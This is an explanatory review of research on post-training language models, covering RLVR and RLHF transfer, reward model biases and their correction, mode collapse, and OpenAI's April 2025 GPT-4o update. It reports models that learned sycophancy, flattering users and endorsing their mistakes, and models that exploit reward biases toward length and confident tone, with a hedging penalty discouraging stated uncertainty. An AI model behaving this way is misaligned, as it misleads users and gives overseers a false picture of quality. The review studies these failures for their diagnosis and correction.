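Most comparisons of RLVR and RLHF can't show how far gains carry over to other tasks, because the two methods differ in both the prompts and the reward. *Where and What to Reward* describes an experiment that changed them one at a time. Yin and colleagues started from the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base and drew 5,000 prompts from each of three pools. The mathematics pool held competition problems. The web pool held mostly science and engineering questions, with some from business, economics and history. The chat pool held ordinary requests without a reference answer, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

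For mathematics, a rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For web questions, a small model compared the final answer with the reference, giving 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it couldn't find a final answer. The alternative, a reward model with eight billion parameters, scored the whole answer without a reference. Every run used PPO with no KL penalty and one sampled answer per prompt. Each run lasted 60 rounds of 1,024 prompts and took about three hours on eight GPUs.

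The table gives percentages. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers over those of older GPT-4 models, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for answer length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
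| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics scores. On MATH500, the chat run finished within a point of the run trained with the mathematics checker, although only 4.4% of the chat run's prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The checker run's lead on AIME is doubtful, because two runs of the same recipe differed by 1.5 points on that test. The lead also reversed when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, with the chat run scoring 15.7% and the checker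 run 13.5%.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already contain some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like. But with just 1,000 chat prompts, the model they trained made well over half of its eventual gain on MATH500, reaching 76.4%. Such brief training probably brings out ability that the base model already had, in which case many kinds of reward would work. The result doesn't show that a reward model could replace the checker in a long run on hard problems, because these runs were short, limited answers to 3,072 tokens and did not use the long reasoning that modern models write before answering.

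The coding gains also need careful interpretation, because some of the mathematics run's final 24-point gain over the base model on HumanEval may come from learning the response format. The run scored only 7.3% after one pass through its prompts, far below the base model, and 81.1% by the fifth pass. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the format. Format learning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since SFT on chat examples raised the score only to 64.6%.

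The open-ended results depended on both the reward and the prompts. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics prompts and 12.7 points with web prompts, where the quality of an answer depends on more than its last line. Chat prompts raised the score further. With the mathematics checker, the score rose from 27.2% after five passes to 29.7% after ten, then levelled off at 29.9% after fifteen. With the web checker, the score was still rising at the end, but General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same checker on 46 times as many web prompts, reached only 30.3%.

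The checker still seems to have helped a good deal with conversation, since the mathematics run went from 4.3% to 29.9% without seeing any chat prompts. Much of this gain may come from basic tidiness, such as finishing answers within the length limit. The base model hit that limit on a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers, and the mathematics run on about 3%. Yin and colleagues also tried Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and found that checker training did almost nothing for its conversation. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 20.8% to about 23%, and its Arena-Hard score moved by about a point in either direction. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised the two scores to 35.1% and 45.9%.

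All these open-ended scores come from judge models. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the three runs it compared in the same order. The chat run kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. Neither test rules out that the reward model and the judges have biases in common that human readers don't share.

Developers often use both rewards, and the order matters because checker training can undo some of the gain from earlier chat training. Training with the mathematics checker first and on chat second gave 83.2% on MATH500, the best of any four-billion-parameter run, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2% but hardly changed the Arena-Hard score. When the second stage used a web checker instead, neither score fell much.

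### Reasoning about a story

RLVR could also help writing indirectly, by teaching useful habits. Toner expected some of these, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into parts, to be useful almost anywhere. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much long reasoning improves writing in *R2-Write*. Qwen3-8B, one of the models they used, can answer with or without written-out reasoning, depending on its instructions, so they could compare the two using the same weights.

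With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 67.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 86.8% to 96.4% on MATH500. Its scores on two writing benchmarks rose much less, from 71.2 to 71.8 out of 100 on WritingBench and from 71.9 to 72.2 on HelloBench. Two other pairs of models showed the same pattern. Higher scores on WritingBench were possible, since GPT-5 scored 85.9.

This comparison turns reasoning on and off after all training is over, so it can't isolate the effect of RLVR. It does show that models that reason very effectively about mathematics gain little from reasoning about a piece of writing. Liu and colleagues then had another model classify the steps in the reasoning. On mathematics, much of the benefit came from checking answers and backtracking. On writing, the models mostly planned and seldom checked or revised a draft, so the useful habits that Toner described had not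 carried over.

Liu and colleagues next taught these habits directly. A writer model produced a draft, and a judge model scored it and gave feedback. The writer turned the feedback into its own reflections, revised the draft and kept the revision if it scored higher. SFT on 3,000 such examples raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.8, with a judge rewarding both the final text and criticisms that improved it. Reinforcement learning without the SFT examples reached 78.4.

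So the small gain from reasoning on writing tasks was not a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues separate matters of taste from faults that a judge can identify, such as repetition, factual mistakes, wrong citations or failure to follow the user's request, and their method targets the faults. A model that drops the seal halfway through a bear story can fix the mistake by rereading. It is harder to say whether rereading also makes the story more moving, and the higher scores may partly reflect what judge models reward.

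### From office work to software

Gains can carry over more easily between two checkable tasks that require similar ways of working. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and other tools. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects.

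The model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, because the model completed too few tasks on its own to learn from. It then practised on all 363 tasks, making eight attempts at each. A program checked the final state of the files and services against several criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. On 40 office tasks held back for testing, the number completed rose from 4 (10.0%) to 11 (27.5%).

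The trained model solved 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the original had failed. Its net gain of 5.8 percentage points on 731 tasks is about 42 tasks, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely by chance, though a second training run could still have produced a different result.

Ritchie and colleagues propose that long office tasks teach a model to keep track of goals and check its work, and the changes in the trained model's behavior fit this explanation. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread less of what it had already seen, and its solutions added about a quarter as many lines of code. In one case, the original model moved some functions without looking for other code that used them, while the trained model searched for those uses and updated them.

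The study can't show that practice against the checker caused the improvement, because Ritchie and colleagues compared only the starting model with the final one. Kimi K2.6 may have passed on its working habits in the first stage, much as Yue and colleagues found can happen in distillation. Ritchie and colleagues also didn't compare the office training with the same amount of software training. The study was done at Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit if office tasks turned out to be widely useful. The result is still encouraging for developers, since a founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, don't transfer as well to other abilities. But all the office tasks had automatic graders and SWE-Bench Pro has tests, so the study provides no evidence about writing or advice.

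### Anthropic and Ord on open-ended progress

Anthropic is much more optimistic about how open-ended skills are developing. Its essay *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), about the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors, considers whether progress might stall and calls this unlikely. Anthropic reports that every capability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve", and that it has not yet seen that curve bend.

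Anthropic's main evidence is that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged success, and the mix of tasks changed over time. These tasks are also open-ended only in a limited sense. The engineer doesn't know in advance what the solution will look like but can often tell whether it worked, and there is no comparable test for a poem or career advice. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, then reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix.

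Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring judgment. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from its best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The results show improvement between models, but not that the models have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The improvement is also hard to compare with a task length that doubles every four months.

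Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is more doubtful about how much such progress implies. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July, Ord gave an example from mathematics, where checkers are strongest. An AI had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Ord found this impressive. But a proof checker confirms answers and doesn't reward a model for asking good questions. There are infinitely many true mathematical statements, and Ord thinks it isn't clear that AI can pick out the interesting ones. Ord also thinks AI can't create a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, which let people ask questions that nobody could have stated before.

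Ord also worries about how people measure progress. Models produce answers that users find convincing, and Ord suspects that as models get better at avoiding detectable mistakes, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove rather than more accurate. If so, approval from users and judge models would make progress on open-ended tasks look faster than it is. This would be much less of a problem for Anthropic's crashing jobs, because a vague answer would not have stopped the crashes.

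Despite its remark about the curve, Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods can close them. It also suggests that AI may acquire research taste after failing at it for a while, as happened with explaining jokes. But it mainly argues that the gaps may not matter much, because ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ord agrees that a great deal depends on what kind of work AI research requires. Ord thinks current models may be able to drive the research themselves if it mostly consists of small changes that a test can confirm, but they have yet to show that they can supply rare creative ideas if it needs those.

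## Fitting a reward model to preferences

Ord's concern about convincing answers applies to reward models because developers fit them to people's choices. If labellers often choose answers for a poor reason, the reward model gives high scores to answers that appeal in the same way, and the language model then learns to produce them. The problem can come from the people who compare the answers, the material they see, the question they are asked, or the way the developer turns their choices into scores.

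### Who compares answers, and what they are asked

Researchers who study stories have used very different raters. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from a Reddit forum where members write stories for shared prompts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a ByteDance study of writing in English and Chinese, used 11 trained raters. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes screenwriters choosing one story from each of 500 pairs and explaining their choices. In *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four language models first scored most of the stories. People then checked the rankings, or made their own where the models strongly disagreed.

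Votes are plentiful, but they depend on more than quality. A story posted early has more time to collect them, so *LitBench* pairs two stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. A small reward model levelled off at 65% accuracy when trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting time, compared with about 70% when trained on pairs chosen to account for it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when raters judge answers to their own questions. A sycophantic reward model favors answers that endorse a user's false belief. A rater who holds that belief may mark down an answer that corrects it. A separate rater is less likely to share the mistake, but may still choose the answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder.

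The prompts limit what a reward model can learn from the comparisons. To learn whether to reward agreement, it needs pairs in which one answer endorses a user's mistake and the other corrects it, and a dataset of bear stories has no such pairs. The source of the answers also matters, because if most of the winning answers come from one language model, that model's phrasing will help predict which answer wins.

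Labellers usually answer a broad question, such as which of two responses they prefer, so a single choice combines judgments of accuracy, usefulness and style. A labeller who can't check a medical claim may go by how confident it sounds, and one in a hurry may favor lists and bold type. Labellers may also prefer familiar wording, a typicality bias that contributes to a narrower range of model outputs.

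Asking raters a more precise question can help. The raters for *Beyond Correctness* scored each text from 0 to 3, with 2 for competent but predictable writing and 3 for work fit to publish. The dataset included a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. This filter removes many accidental preferences, but also the close calls, which a reward model will constantly have to score in training.

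### From choices to scores

A reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, written h (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*). Its final layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score.

The numbers in h reflect length, layout and tone as well as meaning. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't distinguish between them, so giving a positive weight to any feature that is more common in preferred answers lowers the loss. In the raw *LitBench* data, the preferred story was longer in 65% of pairs. A reward model whose only input was which story was longer would minimise its loss by scoring that story ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher. Part of this bonus may be deserved, since a well-developed plot takes space, but the comparisons don't show how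 much.

Suppose a fitted reward equals quality plus 0.002 per token. One answer has 200 tokens and a quality of 1.0, and another has 700 tokens and a quality of 0.4.

| Answer | Quality | Bonus for length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 700 tokens | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The reward model scores the long answer 0.4 higher than the short one, even though the long answer is worse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that about 60% of people would choose the long answer. Optimisation can turn this mild preference into a strong one. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the tuned model will write the long one e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the short one.

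In mathematics, a checker would expose the problem, because a developer who trained against this reward would see the average reward rise while accuracy fell.

An essay has no answer key to check the reward against. The developer can see from token counts that essays are getting longer, but longer essays may be better, and their higher rewards suggest that they are. New readers could object to the padding, but if they share the original labellers' taste for length, they will approve of it too.

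Shapira and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A checker that rewards the wrong thing is badly specified and can be fixed. A reward model that favors agreement may accurately summarize biased choices, so collecting more choices from the same kind of rater won't remove the bias.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when biased choices produce a biased reward. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the choices, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction when the average log-odds of labellers choosing an agreeing answer over a correction are above zero. For example, if labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such comparison, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), so agreement gets about 0.41 more reward than correction.

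An answer that agrees with the user can win most comparisons and still get a lower reward than corrections get on average. Suppose it wins 60% of the time against each of nine mediocre corrections, but only 1% of the time against one excellent correction. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, because the strong preference for the excellent correction outweighs the nine slight preferences for agreement.

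Optimisation then amplifies the effect of any reward gap. Suppose that the reference model endorses a user's mistake 10% of the time, and that every agreeing answer earns 0.41 more than every correction. With β at 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, which raises its share from 10% to roughly 86%. Agreement has less room to grow if the reference model almost never endorses the mistake, so a model that gives the correction a very high probability is better protected.

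To measure how often reward models favor sycophantic answers, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, choosing from more answers made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

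### Accuracy on creative writing

Reward models do well on tests where the worse answer has an identifiable fault. *Beyond Correctness* cites accuracies of up to 95% on RewardBench, a benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. Accuracy is much lower when two texts differ mainly in literary quality.

| Test | Chance | General reward models | Best general judge model | Best model trained on stories |
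|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LitBench*: choose one of two | 50% | Not tested | 73% | 78% |
| *StoryAlign*: choose one of four | 25% | 15–50% | 66% | 75% |
| *Beyond Correctness*: choose one of two | 50% | 53% on average | 69% | Not tested |

Some of the reward models that Xia and colleagues tested did worse than random guessing, partly because they tended to score machine-written stories above human ones. Xia and colleagues trained a better one on about 100,000 story pairs. Roughly 30,000 of these paired a human story with a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, which may partly teach a reward model to recognise human prose. But the new model also did well on a separate test that used only machine-written stories. People ranked 16 stories for each prompt, and the model picked a worse story than a rival reward model did in fewer than 30% of cases.

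The 53% average for *Beyond Correctness* covers four conventional reward models, which give each text a single score. Two of them have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Excluding both sets of English results raises the average only to about 55%, so the main finding does not change. One model, built for mathematics, scored 18% on Chinese poetry and 62% on role-playing.

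*Beyond Correctness* also reports 81.8% accuracy for a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, and argues that judging style requires such reasoning. That figure is for one model in English, and two others of the same type scored 57% and 63%. In *LitBench*, a model trained to reason first reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 78% for a similar model that simply named the better story. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a model that compares two texts against criteria written for each request, and about 78% for the best conventional models on the same benchmark. Reasoning may help, but the benefit seems to depend a good deal on how a model learned to reason about writing.

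Some of the gap between 78% and perfect accuracy is unavoidable because readers disagree with one another. If readers split 70–30 over every pair of stories, a model that always picks the majority's favorite will match a randomly chosen reader only 70% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is probably above that on *LitBench*, because *LitBench* uses totals of many votes, which are steadier than one reader's choice, and leaves out pairs with similar totals. The exact limit is unknown, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining error a better reward model could remove.

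### Biases in current reward models

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a reward model prefers an answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for particular biases by changing one feature of an answer at a time. Four were recent, highly ranked models, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so a preference for the wrong answer was a mistake.

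The test for length used school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the two shorter solutions but usually chose the correct one once it was padded, so it was evidently responding to length. The newer models tended to make the opposite mistake, choosing the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

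The newer models were no better at handling hedged answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers, and all five models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on such scores would get more reward for leaving out its uncertainty.

The test for agreement added a user's suggestion only to questions that a reward model had answered correctly by itself. The table shows how often the model then gave the suggested answer the highest score. The first column should be 0% and the second 100%.

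| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The AllenAI model almost always favored the user's answer when it was right, and still favored it 58% of the time when it was wrong, even though the model could answer these questions correctly. Fein and colleagues also found weaker biases. Moving the correct option within a list shifted preferences by 2–28%. Scores also rose or fell with how closely a text resembled a particular language model's style. These correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2–0.4 for some pairs of reward model and style.

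Formatting can also outweigh accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives two explanations of why leaves change color, a long one with bold type and a made-up "autumn hormone", and a short, plain one that is correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the false explanation 0.016 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference means that each explanation has an almost equal chance of being preferred, but a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer would keep the false one every time.

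The same bias appears when reward models are compared with human votes on real chatbot answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on cases where people preferred one answer but superficial style favored the other. On average, the models agreed with the human choice only 33% of the time. Overall accuracy would be higher, since the test selects cases where style is misleading, but a score below 50% means that style regularly overrode whatever people had valued.

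### Correcting a known bias

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed penalty for each token. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.002 per token leaves rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, which match the quality of the two answers. But a real developer doesn't know the size of the bonus. A penalty of 0.004 would outweigh the bonus by 0.002 per token. A 100-token answer of quality 0.9 would then score higher than the 200-token answer of quality 1.0, by 0.7 to 0.6.

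Shinoda and colleagues compared three corrections that don't require retraining the reward model. The first subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character. The second, regression, estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Their own method finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity most closely follows length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt. It then holds these neurons at their median values while the model scores an answer. The table gives FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers.

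| Correction | Better answer has the richer style | Worse answer has the richer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing selected neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Regression reversed the bias and left overall accuracy unchanged. Fixing the neurons avoided this trade-off but barely changed this reward model's scores. The neuron fix was somewhat more useful for labelling DPO data. A Llama model tuned on the adjusted labels won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 49.7%, and its length-corrected score rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. The length penalty raised the corrected score further, to 44.0%, but lowered the ordinary win rate to 46.9%.

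Matched pairs can isolate a bias without a guess at its size. They can be built into the training data, as in *LitBench*, which discards story pairs until the winner is longer about as often as it is shorter. Before this step, the fitted reward model scored the longer story much higher in most cases. After balancing, length no longer predicts the winner overall, though it may still do so for particular kinds of story.

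Fein and colleagues applied matched pairs to reward models that were already trained. They recorded h for concise and padded versions of the same correct solutions. They then subtracted the concise average from the padded average and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction, p, that represents padding. When the model scores a new answer, they remove the part of h that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h)p, so the reward head can no longer respond to that direction.

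For the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a different benchmark. When each of the five reward models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. A direction built from hedged and blunt answers also reduced the bias against uncertainty. The bias toward agreeing with users was harder to remove, because reducing support for mistaken users caused other losses, such as less support for users who were right. A reward model has to assess users' claims to tell the two groups apart.

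Penalizing agreement has the same difficulty. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and prove that it changes the tuned model as little as possible. If the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.41 higher than every correction, the penalty is 0.41. The penalty should apply only when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong, so the developer must know when the user is wrong and have a reliable way to detect agreement.

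In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replaced the single hidden score with a weighted sum of named criteria and fitted the weights to a language model's rankings. They found that the fitted sum rewarded sycophancy. To detect sycophancy, they had a judge compare each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Penalising the difference made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics absent from training.

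These methods require a developer to name the bias in advance. Yang and colleagues instead train the reward model to divide h into a part that predicts preferences and a part that doesn't, and connect only the first to the reward head. Liu and colleagues start from a list of possible biases but choose which to correct for each new dataset, based on how strongly each bias affects its scores. On the test where style conflicts with human choices, their method raised average accuracy from 33% to 51%, which is still only about as good as random guessing.

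### How one correction can create another bias

Successfully removing a bias can still make the trained model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimisation may move to another bias. Suppose the invented reward also includes a bonus of 0.5 for a confident tone. One answer to a factual question is careful and correct, with 700 tokens and a quality of 1.0. Another is blunt and partly wrong, with 200 tokens and a quality of 0.6.

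| Answer | Original reward | Reward after removing the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, 700 tokens | 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Blunt, 200 tokens | 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |

The careful answer originally scored higher because its length bonus made up for the confidence bonus it didn't get. Without the length bonus, the blunt answer scores higher, so optimisation will now favor the worse answer even though the correction worked as intended. The corrected reward would get a perfect score on a test set in which all the answers sound equally confident.

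The example assumes that length and confidence are related, and in practice they are. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to give it lower scores. Agreement and length can also be related. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who Reddit users had judged were in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

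They then looked for substitution in real training, using GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
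| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The runs without a penalty kept roughly the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction worked. Agreement with users didn't change significantly, so penalizing one bias doesn't strengthen all the others. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by a large amount compared with the rise in confidence, and some of that fall may have happened because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact.

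Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Gain with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Benchmarks for reward models can't distinguish these outcomes, because they use a fixed set of answers, while training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that have different reference models but the same reward, correction and benchmark, and therefore the same benchmark scores. Optimisation succeeds in one case and leads to a side effect, substitution or overcorrection in the others. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer wouldn't distinguish the cases either.

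They also prove that the right measurements can distinguish between the outcomes. A developer has to optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the resulting answers on true quality and every other bias of concern. They recommend doing this with a short training run or by choosing the best of many answers, using at least two different reference models. They also suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the overall scale of the reward, which matters as much as β.

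None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all this evidence. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained model, but their developers hadn't checked enough other features to rule out a side effect. A standard check can also mislead, as it did for the regression method that Shinoda and colleagues also tested. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

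The proposed test is easiest to carry out on tasks with an answer key, where it is least needed. TriviaQA has one, so the fall in accuracy was easy to see. The quality of essays has to be judged by readers or judge models, which may have the same biases as the reward. A developer can still measure length and confidence after training, and an unexpected change in either is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the essays got better or worse.

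### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a model with a serious bias toward agreeing with users after tests that had looked good. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and was rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

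The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback.

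Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement encourages sycophancy. The episode fits their conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without those ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality had generally looked good. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations required for release measured it.

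The user trial was ill-suited to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs feedback as the new reward signal. If users gave flattery a thumbs-up, both the training reward and the trial results would improve. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on that feedback or on a fixed set of questions. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment.

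## Why optimising a preference reward narrows outputs

Training against a reward model with no bias toward length, confidence or agreement could still make a language model's answers more alike. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability.

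### Small gaps and slight majorities

If the reference model writes two bear stories equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, then at the optimum the trained model writes the higher-scoring story exp(0.1/β) times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 2.7 to 1, so the even split becomes 73 to 27. With β at 0.02, it is 148 to 1, and the split becomes 99.3 to 0.7. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting, which would give a ratio of more than 10⁴³ to 1.

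Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 between two stories means that 52.5% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. So the reward model may describe readers' preferences accurately, while the tuned model almost stops writing a story that nearly half of them liked better.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a general rule. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the optimal model writes A with probability proportional to π_ref(A) · p^(1/β), and B with probability proportional to π_ref(B) · (1 − p)^(1/β). This is because the Bradley–Terry formula sets the reward gap at ln[p/(1 − p)], and the solution divides that gap by β and exponentiates it. At β = 1, a model that started out equally likely to write A or B would end up writing them in the same proportions as raters prefer them.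 Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the majority's odds to a power between 10 and 100.

The table shows how often the tuned model writes A, starting from an even split.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

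DPO has the same optimum, so it also amplifies majorities. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which 55% of people favor a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% favor three other policies. If the rewards reflected those shares, a model tuned with β = 0.1 would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

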